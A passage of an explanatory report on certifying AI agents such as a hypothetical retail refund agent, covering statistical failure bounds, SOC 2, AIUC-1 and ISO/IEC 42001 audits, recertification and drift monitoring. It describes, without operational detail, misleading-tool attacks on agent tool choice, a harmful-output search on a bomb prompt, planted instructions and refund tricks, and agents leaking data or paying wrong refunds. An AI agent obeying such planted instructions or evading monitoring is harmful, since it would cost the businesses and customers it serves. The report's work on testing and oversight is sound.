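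Four small open models picked a suitable tool from the untouched pool between 71% and 77% of the time. Adding false labels or near copies lowered the upper bound on success to about 20%, partly because that test required ten correct choices in a row. A fairer comparison is one round with false labels, where the bound fell from 81% to 50%. Always keeping a suitable tool on the shortlist raised the ten-round figure only from 20% to 43%, so the model often chose the wrong tool even when a suitable one was available. None of the five defences that Yeon tried raised either of the two worst results above 50%.

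Yeon's certificate puts an upper bound on an agent's chance of success, which is good evidence that the agent is fragile. It can't reassure a buyer, because an upper bound of 99% is compatible with any lower success rate. A buyer needs a lower bound on the success rate, or equivalently an upper bound on the failure rate, which the tester can calculate from the same trials.

Nazeri and colleagues instead calculated a lower bound on the failure rate. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the possible answers form a branching tree. The probability of any answer is the product of the probabilities along its branch. A search program follows the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Unexplored branches can only increase this total, so it is a proven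 minimum for the failure rate.

In one experiment, researchers asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of a bomb. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers and put an upper bound of about 5% on the probability of one. With the same computing budget, the search proved that this probability was at least 4 in 10 million. If every one of the retailer's 900,000 conversations carried that risk, the chance of at least one failure in 90 days would be about 30%. A sample with no failures therefore doesn't justify certifying that an agent will never fail.

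The proof applies to a single prompt, and the program recognised harm only by searching for three chemical names. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which Jawad and colleagues note that many commercial services do not reveal. A certifier would need the vendor's cooperation to use it.

### Agents with the same failure rate

Two agents can fail equally often and still pose very different risks. If one always fails on orders with two discounts, the retailer can send those orders to an employee, but it can't do this if the other fails at random. Rabanser and colleagues therefore divide reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task turn out alike, robustness is whether performance survives changes in conditions, predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety combines the frequency of violations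 with their severity.

They ran each task five times, using the simulated airline tasks and 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. For each task they calculated

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and then averaged over the tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency was low in all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Over 24 months of new releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the general ones.

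Results on predictability were mixed. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on the general tasks their confidence was not noticeably better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The retailer needs that separation if it wants the agent to pass doubtful refunds to an employee. An agent that fails in 1 conversation in 100 but flags nearly all of those failures may be safer than one that fails in 1 in 1,000 without warning.

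For safety, Rabanser and colleagues use the formula

safety = 1 − probability of a violation × average severity of a violation

with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that commits a medium violation in 2% of tasks scores 0.99, as does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. They leave safety out of their overall score because an average can conceal rare disasters. For the same reason, a certificate should give each kind of failure its own limit. The retailer might accept 1 wrong refund in 10,000 conversations but only 1 disclosure of another customer's data in a million, and the second limit would take 3 million clean trials to support.

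### Four assumptions

The arithmetic is valid only if the test cases match real use, the trials are independent, the judge recognises failures, and the system stays the same.

**Test cases must match real use**, because the overall failure rate depends on the mix of conversations. Suppose the agent fails in 1 ordinary conversation in 100,000 but in 1 gift return in 1,000. If gift returns make up 2% of conversations in December, the overall rate is 0.3 in 10,000. If they make up 20% in January, the rate is 2.1 in 10,000, about twice the certified limit of 1 in 10,000. A certifier could set a separate limit for each type of conversation, but each type would need its own 30,000 trials without a failure.

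METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its horizons, often by a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are publicly available cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7.

Deliberate attacks have no natural mix of cases for a test to copy. In Yeon's experiment with false labels, the bound on success was 37% when the misleading tools ignored the agent's earlier choices and 20% when they adapted to them. A failure rate under attack applies to a particular attacker, which the certificate has to specify.

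**Independent trials.** A tester might reach 5,000 trials by running 500 scripted conversations ten times each. If the agent always responds to a given script in the same way, only 500 of those trials are independent, and the bound rises from 6 to 60 in 10,000. With the milder correlation that METR assumed in one alternative calculation, the bound would be about 9 in 10,000. Nguyen and Fithian describe the independence assumption in METR's original method as "certainly wrong", though they add that the estimated success curves may still be right. A confidence bound is more sensitive to this error because it depends directly on the number of independent trials. Trials drawn from live traffic are also correlated when customers copy one another.

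Measuring the failure rate requires a reliable judge. Thirty thousand conversations are a lot for people to read, so testers often use another language model. Yeon checked 200 of the judge's decisions against human ones and found 93% agreement. Correcting the errors moved the two lowest bounds by at most 5 percentage points. A shift of that size matters little when the bound is 20%, but it would far exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000.

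If a judge catches only half of the failures, the true bound is twice the calculated one. An auditor can test for this by planting known failures among the transcripts. To show with 95% confidence that the judge catches at least 99% of wrong refunds, the auditor needs about 300 planted ones, and the judge must catch them all. If the judge also wrongly flags 1% of good conversations, someone has to review 300 cases in a test of 30,000 before the certifier can say the run had no failures.

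**The system must stay unchanged.** The bound applies only to the configuration the tester ran, including settings a buyer might not think about. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random a language model's answers are. Nazeri and colleagues sampled the same model with the same prompt and found no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 but four at 1.0.

### The limits of testing

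The classic objection to this view comes from aviation. Rabanser and colleagues note that the target there is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can establish such a rate. By the rule of three, establishing it would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take 340 years.

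Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If someone starts with no information about a program's failure rate and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. By the same reasoning, if the refund agent completed 30,000 conversations without a failure, it would have an even chance of completing the next 30,000 without one, and about a 3% chance of completing all 900,000.

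Testers of AI agents have an advantage over testers of aircraft, because they can run thousands of copies at once against simulated customers. If a simulated conversation cost 10 cents, 30,000 would cost $3,000 and 270 million would cost $27 million, which is expensive but possible. A harder problem is that a simulator produces only the kinds of customer it can imitate. If some other kind turns up once in 100,000 real conversations, the retailer will meet about nine of them in 90 days. The agent could fail with all of them, and even 270 million simulated conversations would not have revealed the problem.

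Defenders of measured rates can answer that most failures don't need such extreme limits. A wrong refund of at most $200 is a nuisance, and six a day cost no more than $1,200. The retailer can keep stricter methods for failures it could not reverse or afford, such as paying a stranger's account. A run-time rule like those in Agent-C can block such payments, and the tester can measure the remaining failures. This seems the best answer for the refund agent, but it is weaker for harms with no limit on their cost, such as the disclosure of customers' private data.

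A certifier can also count evidence from before the test. In the simplest version of the calculation, earlier experience is worth m clean trials, and after n new ones the bound is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/(m + n))

If a previous version's record is worth m = 20,000 trials, the certifier needs only 10,000 more to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. Justifying m is hard when the new version may behave differently. Littlewood and Strigini's argument applies fully to very low rates. To support a limit of 1 in a million with 30,000 new trials, the certifier must already have evidence worth 2.97 million trials, so the new tests contribute about 1% of the total.

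Evidence from live use can fill some of the gap, and it comes from real customers instead of simulated ones. Someone still has to look for the failures, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to complain. If employees check 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a day and find nothing wrong, they will have the required 30,000 after a month.

But the sample certificate sets its limit for every week, not for a month. At that pace, employees would check 7,000 conversations a week, and finding no failures would support a limit of only about 4 in 10,000. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 every week, they would have to check 30,000 of the week's 70,000 conversations. For 95% confidence in all 13 weeks together, they would have to check about 56,000 a week, or four-fifths of the agent's conversations.

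## Third view: certify the controls around the agent and retest on a schedule

Few retailers would pay people to read 56,000 conversations a week, and many want to use agents now. Supporters of a third view would therefore certify the controls around the agent. These include the refund limit in the payment software, the list of employees who may edit the agent's instructions, the logs, the alarm that sounds when refunds jump, and the agent's off switch. An auditor can inspect them all before the sale, and a tester can attack the agent every few months to see whether the controls still work.

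Suppose an update raises the refund agent's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 conversations to 10 in 10,000. If nobody notices, the agent pays about 900 wrong refunds over the 90 days. If an alarm goes off and an employee stops the agent within two days, it pays about 20. The retailer gets this benefit without knowing either failure rate in advance.

Companies already buy software this way. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant describes and judges a service company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality, under rules set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a past period, often six or twelve months. The accountant might pick 25 employees who left during that period, check whether the company closed their accounts on time, and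 list the exceptions. The report doesn't promise that nobody will break in, but customers accept it because each would otherwise have to send its own inspectors.

The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 leaves out risks specific to agents, such as instructions that an attacker hides in a message. AIUC-1, the private standard from AIUC, is meant to cover them. In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that AICPA and AIUC had launched a joint certification. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of the SOC 2 and AIUC-1 reviews.

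### How a vendor gets an AIUC-1 certificate

For the refund agent, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. **Scoping.** The vendor and the assessors settle which agent the certificate will cover. According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, a company with several agents usually starts with the riskiest. An agent that can send money would be an obvious choice.
2. **Gap assessment.** AIUC's staff and the vendor gather policies, technical documents, safeguards and test procedures, and compare them with the requirements. The vendor then fixes what is missing.
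3. **Audit of the controls.** An outside auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, as the audit firm Sensiba describes it. The auditor might find the line that rejects refunds above $200 and then look in the logs for a refund that it rejected.
4. **Adversarial testing.** Testers try to make the agent invent facts, leak data, obey planted instructions or misuse its tools. The vendor repairs the weaknesses they find before certification.
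5. **Report and certificate.** The auditor sends a final report to AIUC, which reviews it and issues the certificate.
6. **Quarterly retests.** The certificate lasts 12 months, but Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* explains that it stays valid only if technical tests take place at least every three months. Fin sells a customer-service agent and holds a certificate itself.
7. **Annual renewal.** The auditor examines the controls again.

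Schellman puts the usual time to certification at four to eight weeks, and Fin at four to ten.

At least eight companies had earned certificates by late November 2026. KPMG (2026) announced one in August for its agent-based product aIQ Capture and named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other holders. The image-generation company Recraft (2025) had earned one in December 2025, and CPA Practice Advisor lists the audit-software company Fieldguide in May. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported the most recent, earned by the finance-software company BlackLine, on 18 November. Sensiba names five established auditors (Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind) and holds provisional accreditation itself. BSI also offers the audit of operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

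### The requirements

The release of 15 July 2026, which AIUC attached to its submission to the Financial Stability Board, has 51 active requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | An example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data out of another's conversation |
| Security | 10 | Detect messages that try to hijack the agent |
| Safety | 12 | Block harmful or off-topic answers |
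| Reliability | 4 | Prevent payments outside the agent's authority |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves a change of model |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use of the agent for cyberattacks |

The submission lists five of the 51 as optional, so at most 46 are mandatory. The number that applies to an agent also depends on its scope. AIUC keeps the full list of designations in an online registry.

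Within each requirement, AIUC separates controls a vendor should have from controls it may have. Under the requirement on unsafe tool calls, which is the most important one for refunds, the vendor should restrict the agent to approved tools, check the details of each call before it runs, cap the number and value of transactions, and log every call. Human approval for sensitive actions is only a control the vendor may have. An AIUC-1 certificate therefore wouldn't by itself show that an employee approves every refund above $200, which the sample certificate for the refund agent assumes.

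The optional requirements are a bigger problem for temporal robustness because they include the controls that would catch slow drift. Three of the five concern what happens after release: flagging high-risk outputs for human review, monitoring the system across its risk categories, and letting users stop or correct it. A fourth, on quality management, includes monitoring after the product reaches the market. A vendor that omits them all still has to keep logs and undergo quarterly tests, but it may have nobody looking at the logs between tests.

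### Tests without a published pass mark

Six of the requirements call for outside testing at least once a quarter, covering adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, off-topic outputs, risks the customer has defined, invented facts and tool calls. AIUC's requirements and controls don't include a pass mark or a maximum failure rate for any of these tests. The vendor has to grade the severity of different failures, set its own thresholds for flagging them, and assign owners and deadlines for repairs.

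AIUC does want assessors to record the standard they apply. In its submission's example of an unauthorized refund, the assessment report gives the acceptance criteria, the findings, the repairs and retest, and the remaining risk. The institution that uses the agent then decides whether that risk is tolerable. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on the institution seeing the report. The public announcements contain much less. KPMG reported that its product had undergone more than 900 technical tests, but not how many it passed or how many it had to pass.

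If all 900 had been independent and free of failures, the upper confidence bound from the second view would be about 33 failures in 10,000, or 33 a day for the refund agent. If 225 of them had tested for one kind of failure, the bound for that kind would be 133 in 10,000. Even then, both bounds would apply only to the attacks the testers chose, not to ordinary customers' requests.

AIUC's controls include only one performance figure. They give a 10% rise or fall in the results of the vendor's own evaluations, only as an example, as a change large enough to need formal approval. If an agent's success rate fell from 99.99% to 91%, the drop would not reach that threshold, but the agent would make about 900 mistakes a day. The 10% figure suits a measure of general quality better than a limit on wrong payments, and a careful vendor would choose a smaller one.

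The controls in a SOC 2 report mostly either work or don't. For example, a company either closed a former employee's account or left it open. Many controls on agents work only some of the time, so SOC 2's lack of a maximum rate of break-ins is a weak precedent for certifying agents without a maximum failure rate. An auditor could find a filter properly installed even though it stops only 90% of malicious messages. A customer who sent 20 different malicious messages would have an 88% chance of getting at least one past it, if each attempt is independent. Inspecting the configuration is nearly enough for a hard cap on refunds, but for a filter the buyer also needs to know how often it fails.

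The schedule has gaps too. A vendor that passes its tests on the first day of the retailer's 90-day period does not have to be tested again until the period is almost over. And if the failure rate had risen tenfold, to 10 in 10,000, a retest of 900 ordinary conversations would have a 41% chance of finding no failures.

### Certificates for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the management system's documents and design, then examines whether the organisation's controls and risk management work in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks.

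Such a certificate covers the management system behind the agent, but a buyer can easily think it covers the agent itself, because the scope statement may name the agent. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives a sample statement that does this, for a fictional company that sells the "Debra AI Agent solution". If the refund agent started paying strangers in week ten, its vendor could still conform to the standard, provided the vendor detected, investigated and corrected the problem as its procedures require.

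ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems, in addition to the general rules for certification bodies in ISO/IEC 17021-1. An accreditor uses it to judge whether a certifier has competent auditors. BSI, for example, holds accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from three accreditors. AIUC-1 has no equivalent outside check, because AIUC accredits the auditors itself.

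| Document | Subject | What the retailer could conclude | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The vendor's general security controls over a past period | The vendor restricts access to customer records | Whether a customer can talk the agent into a refund |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The vendor's management of AI | The vendor assesses risks and has a process for correcting mistakes | Whether this agent's refund cap works |
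| Accreditation under ISO/IEC 42006 | The body that issued the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The body's auditors meet a common standard | Anything about the agent |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One identified agentic system | The refund tool has checks, caps and logs, and testers have attacked the agent | How often it pays wrong refunds, and whether the retailer's own settings match |

These documents complement one another. Fieldguide's *What AIUC-1 Certification Means for AI in Audit* reports that the company holds AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 Type 2, and Zeltser advises buyers to look for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001. But holding all three wouldn't supply the failure rate or the confidence level in the sample certificate.

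### Zeltser's objections

Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, but he objects that the vendor has too much say over what the assessment covers. In his reading, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one, which one to submit, and which tools, data flows and uses to include. The refund agent's vendor could submit a version that looks up orders but can't issue refunds, then advertise the company as certified. Zeltser warns that a scope such as "the agent", with no tools or model versions listed, usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer will use. The vendor also picks its auditor, which raises the question of who should choose and pay the certifier.

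AIUC's submission partly answers this. In it, AIUC proposes a definition of an agent and recommends that an assessment cover the whole agentic system. AIUC also accepts that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured the product properly, and recommends that the customer review its own deployment. But AIUC offered this as advice to financial institutions and their regulators. None of the 51 requirements obliges a vendor to include its riskiest tool in the scope, and a document dividing security duties between the platform and the customer is optional.

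Zeltser also objects that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements in the Safety and Society domains. The July release confirms this for Society. Its two requirements in that domain, on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both allow a vendor to "implement or document" its guardrails. The main evidence for each is test results from the developer of the underlying model. This is understandable, since a company that sells a refund agent is badly placed to test a model's knowledge of chemical weapons, but it means the vendor is submitting the developer's document.

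He is only partly right about Safety. A written list of risks satisfies one requirement, but three others need outside tests every quarter. *AIUC-1 Explained*, by the security company Mindgard, describes the security, safety and reliability domains as needing adversarial tests that paperwork can't replace. AIUC also wants evidence that controls worked in the deployed environment, such as configurations, logs and demonstrations, as well as evidence of how the vendor designed them. A buyer can check a particular certificate by asking which requirements the vendor met with documents alone.

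### Levels of assurance

Audits differ in how much the auditor relies on the vendor's word, separately from how many controls the auditor examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit relies on the vendor's word. The proposal is meant for the companies that develop the most capable AI models, and it would have auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, governance and internal-only systems. AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani is among the paper's many co-authors.

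They recommend AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, as a baseline for all frontier developers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At the two higher levels, auditors take progressively less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company.

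Brundage and colleagues judge AAL-3 and AAL-4 "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". They call for research to make these levels possible at an acceptable cost, and for leading developers to run pilots so that the techniques and procedures can mature. In the case of the refund agent, an auditor can check that every refund in the vendor's log followed the rules. To rule out deception, the auditor would also have to establish that the log omits nothing, that the tested model is the one serving customers, and that no other system pays refunds by a different route. A company can have good reasons to keep its model and trade secrets confidential, so the auditor needs ways to check these things without copying everything. The auditor also has to find enough skilled people and keep them independent.

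On this scale, an AIUC-1 audit is probably near AAL-1, although its auditors see production code and logs. That may be enough for a retailer whose losses are capped, but a bank that lets an agent move large sums might reasonably want a higher level.

### What an auditing standard for temporal robustness would have to fix

Neither AIUC-1 nor ISO/IEC 42001 is designed to certify that an agent stays robust over time. A standard that was could reuse much of both but would have to be stricter on several points.

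It would start with the definition of the system. AIUC's list of what makes up an agentic system is a good basis, but a version number doesn't describe an agent that accumulates memory. The standard would have to require tests with the memory an agent has at stated ages, say when new, after one month and after three months, and make clear whether the testers used the vendor's configuration or the retailer's.

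Auditors would also need access to the logs at their source. If the vendor picks the conversations, it can leave out the embarrassing ones, so the auditor has to draw the sample from the complete record. Under AIUC-1, the vendor should keep logs for a suitable period, but full records of every step the agent took and protection against later editing are optional. A temporal standard would make both mandatory and require the vendor to keep the logs for longer than the certified period. AIUC argues, persuasively, that auditors should rely on records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and results rather than on the model's written reasoning, which may not match what the model did. Access to the model's internals matters less for refunds, except when auditors use methods such as Nazeri and colleagues' search for rare harmful answers.

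Choosing the tests is harder. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, and to protect the criteria against gaming. The requirements can be public as long as the test conversations are secret. But a hosted agent runs on the vendor's computers, where the vendor can read every message afterwards, so testers can use each conversation only once. They also need the tests to be comparable from quarter to quarter, because an entirely new set might be easier. One solution is to write many versions of each scenario at the start, assign them to quarters at random and keep the later ones sealed. Test accounts should look like ordinary customers, so that neither the vendor nor the agent can give them special treatment.

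The spacing of the tests also affects how soon a failure is found. Suppose the budget allows 3,600 test conversations a year, which the tester can run as 900 every quarter or about ten a day. If an update suddenly makes the agent fail in 1 conversation in 100, the quarterly tests will almost certainly reveal it, but only after about 45 days on average. Daily tests would find the first failure after about ten days. If the failure rate rises only to 1 in 1,000, both schedules take more than three months on average. Spreading out the tests therefore finds large, sudden failures much sooner but helps very little with small ones, which need a bigger sample. The Australian government's *Statement 28* requires its agencies to stress-test the reliability of AI output "over an extended period", but doesn't specify how long. Brundage and colleagues would match the method to the speed of change, with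 occasional deep reviews of governance, extra reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring of whatever changes daily.

The best way to make the third view precise may be for a standard to set thresholds for detection as well as for failure. Showing each week that the failure rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000 took 30,000 reviewed conversations a week with no failures. Suppose the standard instead required a 95% chance of noticing, within a week, that the rate had risen to 10 in 10,000. Reviewers could meet that requirement by checking about 4,750 conversations a week and raising the alarm when they find two failures. An agent exactly at its permitted rate would set off a false alarm about one week in twelve. This takes less than a sixth as many reviews and assures the retailer that a serious deterioration is unlikely to last much more than a week, though it gives no such assurance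 about smaller ones. The standard would also have to fix in advance which results lead to a certificate, a repair or a suspension, since a vendor with a sale at stake will find reasons to excuse a bad result afterwards.

Auditor competence needs its own requirements. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* makes the profession's case for using accountants, who are licensed and follow rules on independence. That helps them gather evidence and report it honestly, but finding a sentence that tricks an agent into paying a stranger takes a different skill. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiers and endorsements for specialties, overseen by an "auditor of auditors". AIUC has an accreditor observe a new audit firm at work, which Sensiba calls a witness audit. An accreditor could also give each firm an agent with 20 known faults and publish how many the firm finds.

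Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report cover its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, with a redacted version for outsiders. AIUC suggests recording the configuration, the criteria version, the test date, the open findings and the current status, such as approved, restricted or suspended. Recording the version matters because AIUC revises its standard every quarter, so two certificates issued six months apart may rest on different requirements.

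To show whether the agent stays robust over time, the report should also give the number of trials and failures for each round. An agent that failed 3, 2, 3 and 2 times in four rounds of 900 trials has the same annual total as one that failed 0, 1, 3 and 6 times. A retailer deciding whether to renew would want to know if its agent's failures were increasing.

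## Fourth view: let the certificate lapse when the system changes

Supporters of a fourth view think a certificate should lapse when the system changes rather than after a fixed term. The refund agent becomes riskier when its model, tools, memory or users change, not simply because time passes. Under a 12-month certificate, an agent that gets a new model in week three would stay certified for the rest of the year, while an agent that hadn't changed would lose its certificate when the term ended.

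Proponents of this view would make the certificate a status that the retailer can check on any day and that holds only while its conditions are met. They argue for this because test results apply only to the configuration tested. If the vendor replaces version 4.2 with version 4.3 on day 15, a 90-day certificate remains valid for about 75 more days, even though nobody has tested the system the retailer is using.

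### Conditions instead of a date

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion from an audit of a frontier AI developer can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety configuration, and define beforehand which changes are material. After a material change, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone reviewed it. Companies would warn auditors of upcoming changes, and auditors would try not to overreact to small ones.

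This view has precedents. Organisations with information-security certificates must maintain their controls continuously, and an aviation organisation must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements. But Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may change far more often, that their behaviour can shift gradually, and that there is no consensus on what should trigger recertification. They list automatic downgrading among the methods of AAL-3, which they thought might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. Monitoring one refund agent is easier than monitoring a whole AI company, so a simpler version of automatic downgrading may be possible sooner.

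AIUC is more specific about the triggers. It defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter the risk, how well a control works, the operating envelope or an earlier assurance conclusion. Its submission to the Financial Stability Board gives ten groups of examples, which the table applies to the refund agent.

| Group of changes in AIUC's list | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
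| Model, provider, fine-tuning or safety settings | Version 4.3 replaces 4.2 |
| Prompts, policies, retrieval sources or guardrails | The retailer extends its return period |
| Data sources, data sensitivity or the mix of live data | Gift returns rise in January |
| Tools and connected systems | The agent can pay by bank transfer |
| Permissions, transaction authority or approval thresholds | The refund limit rises to $2,000 |
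| Memory, autonomy, delegation or work with other agents | The agent starts keeping notes on customers |
| Monitoring, logging, recovery or human oversight | The retailer halves its review team |
| Hosting, supply chain or critical suppliers | The vendor moves to another cloud company |
| Scale, geography, customers or intended use | The retailer opens in Canada |
| Threats, incidents, worse performance or new capabilities | A successful refund trick appears on a forum |

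When someone can show that one of these changes leaves the rest of the system unaffected, AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to voiding the whole assessment. If a change takes the system outside its operating envelope, the institution using it should revisit the decision to deploy it before expanding its use.

The list works well as a prompt for human judgement, but it has no thresholds. An automatic rule would need to specify how far gift returns must rise before the certificate lapses. The certifier also can't see most of these events. The vendor knows about the model, the retailer knows about its review team, and possibly neither knows about the forum. So the vendor and the retailer would both need a contractual duty to report changes.

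*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) applies the same idea to a narrower property. Its "autonomy certificate" would state how independently an agent may act, on five levels named after the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer). The developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent and a written argument that it stays at or below a certain level, and the third party tests that claim privately.

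The certificate applies to one set of technical specifications and one operating environment, and a change to either can invalidate it. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates situations in which the agent may need the user's approval. The developer renews the certificate by repeating the whole procedure, although Feng and colleagues would allow a faster one for minor updates.

### Three certificates over the same 90 days

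Suppose the vendor installs a new model on the first day of week three. On the first day of week six, the retailer adds a tool that sends refunds by bank transfer when a customer's card has expired. The agent's memory grows throughout.

A one-year certificate stays valid when the model changes. If it follows AIUC-1's quarterly retest schedule, the first outside test of the new model may come ten weeks after customers start using it.

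A certificate that lapses when the system changes ends in week three. If reassessment takes four weeks, the short end of Schellman's estimate for a first certification, it finishes in week seven. The bank-transfer tool arrives in week six, so the certifier would be signing for a system that no longer exists. If the assessors start again when the tool arrives, the retailer has a valid certificate for 41 of the 90 days. If each reassessment takes three days instead, the retailer has a valid certificate for 84 days.

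The agent's growing memory makes it hard to decide when this kind of certificate should lapse. If new notes count as a change, the certificate lapses after the first conversation, and if they don't, memory growth never makes it lapse. A sensible rule would keep the certificate valid while the memory stays within the range tested, such as up to 90 days of notes.

**A certificate that permits agreed changes** comes with a plan that the certifier approves at the start. For the refund agent, the plan might have three rules:

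- The vendor may install a newer model from the same developer if the complete system first passes 30,000 sealed test conversations without a wrong refund, using a copy of the live agent's memory.
- The vendor may repair existing tools but may not add a new way of paying.
- The vendor deletes notes older than 90 days.

The new model could then go live in week three without a gap in certification. The bank-transfer tool is outside the plan, so the certificate would not cover it until someone tests it. The payment software could block bank transfers until then, which would also show that the new tool can't affect the rest of the system.

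| | One-year certificate | Lapses on change | Permits agreed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model, week 3 | Stays valid | Lapses until reassessment | Stays valid if the model passed the agreed test first |
| New payment tool, week 6 | Stays valid | Lapses again | Stays valid only while bank transfers are blocked |
| Growing memory | No effect | No effect unless the certificate sets a limit | Stays valid within the tested range |
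| Main danger for the retailer | Relying on a system nobody has tested | Long periods without a certificate | A plan that permits too much |

The agreed plan looks best for this retailer, but most of the difficulty then lies in deciding which changes the plan should allow. If it let the vendor install any model that "performs at least as well" on the vendor's own tests, the certificate would remain valid but be nearly worthless.

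### Checking which system is running

A certificate tied to one configuration is useful only if somebody can tell whether that configuration is still running. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check this at AAL-2 and above. There are several ways to check, and they detect different things.

The cheapest way to detect a change is a version record. The certifier runs each prompt, rule and settings file through a hash function, which turns the file into a short code that changes if even one character does. It stores the codes with the certificate, and the retailer compares them with the codes of the files in use. This catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer editing the refund instructions without telling anyone. But the vendor supplies the codes for the files in use, so a dishonest vendor could send the old ones. And if the vendor rents its model from another company, it may know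 only the model's name and version number.

A signed attestation requires less trust in the vendor. A secure chip in the server computes the codes as the software loads and signs them with a key that the vendor can't read. The retailer's payment software could then accept refund requests only from servers with the certified codes. Without this check, the vendor could run the certified system on one server and send most customers to another.

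Brundage and colleagues place hardware attestation at AAL-4, which they judge infeasible today. They report a related trial in which Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute ran evaluations in secure areas of Nvidia H100 chips, protecting both sides' secrets, though only on small systems that were not in production. Even a perfect attestation would show only that the software is the same, and the agent's memory could still have changed its behaviour.

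The third way is to compare outputs, which works even when nobody outside the developer can inspect the model. The auditor runs 1,000 sealed conversations at certification and repeats them later. Suppose the agent approved a refund in 40% of them the first time and 46% the second. If nothing had changed, a gap of more than 4.3 percentage points would occur by chance at most about one time in twenty, so something has probably changed.

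The auditor can compare the length of replies, the choice of tools and the wording in the same way. To judge all of these together, the auditor scores how much the two sets of transcripts differ. The auditor then shuffles the transcripts into two random piles thousands of times and counts how often the piles differ by at least as much. If this happens in fewer than one shuffle in 1,000, the auditor raises an alarm. The threshold is strict because the test is repeated. Daily tests over 90 days would produce four or five false alarms at a threshold of one in 20, but at one in 1,000 the chance of any false alarm is about 9%.

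A comparison of this kind shows that the agent has changed, but not whether it has become worse. A new model with a friendlier tone will set off the alarm, but an increase in wrong refunds from 1 to 10 in 10,000 may not, because it adds only about one failure per 1,000 conversations. The comparison is therefore better for deciding when to retest than for replacing the retest. It can also help find the cause of a change. If the agent behaves differently with its live memory but not with the memory it had at certification, the notes in its live memory are the likely cause.

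### How long a rise in failures goes unseen

Drift has no release date, so somebody has to find it in the conversations themselves. Suppose the failure rate rises to 10 in 10,000. With 10,000 conversations a day, the agent pays ten wrong refunds daily. If reviewers read a random 1% of the conversations and recognise every failure they read, they see one failure every ten days on average:

1 ÷ (10,000 × 0.001 × 0.01) = 10 days

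By then the agent has paid about 100 wrong refunds. There is a 5% chance that the reviewers see no wrong refunds for 30 days, by which time the agent has paid about 300.

If reviewers read one conversation in 100, the first failure they find will be, on average, the agent's hundredth, however often the agent fails. A higher failure rate means they find it sooner, but they can reduce the number of failures that come before it only by reading more conversations or choosing better which ones to read.

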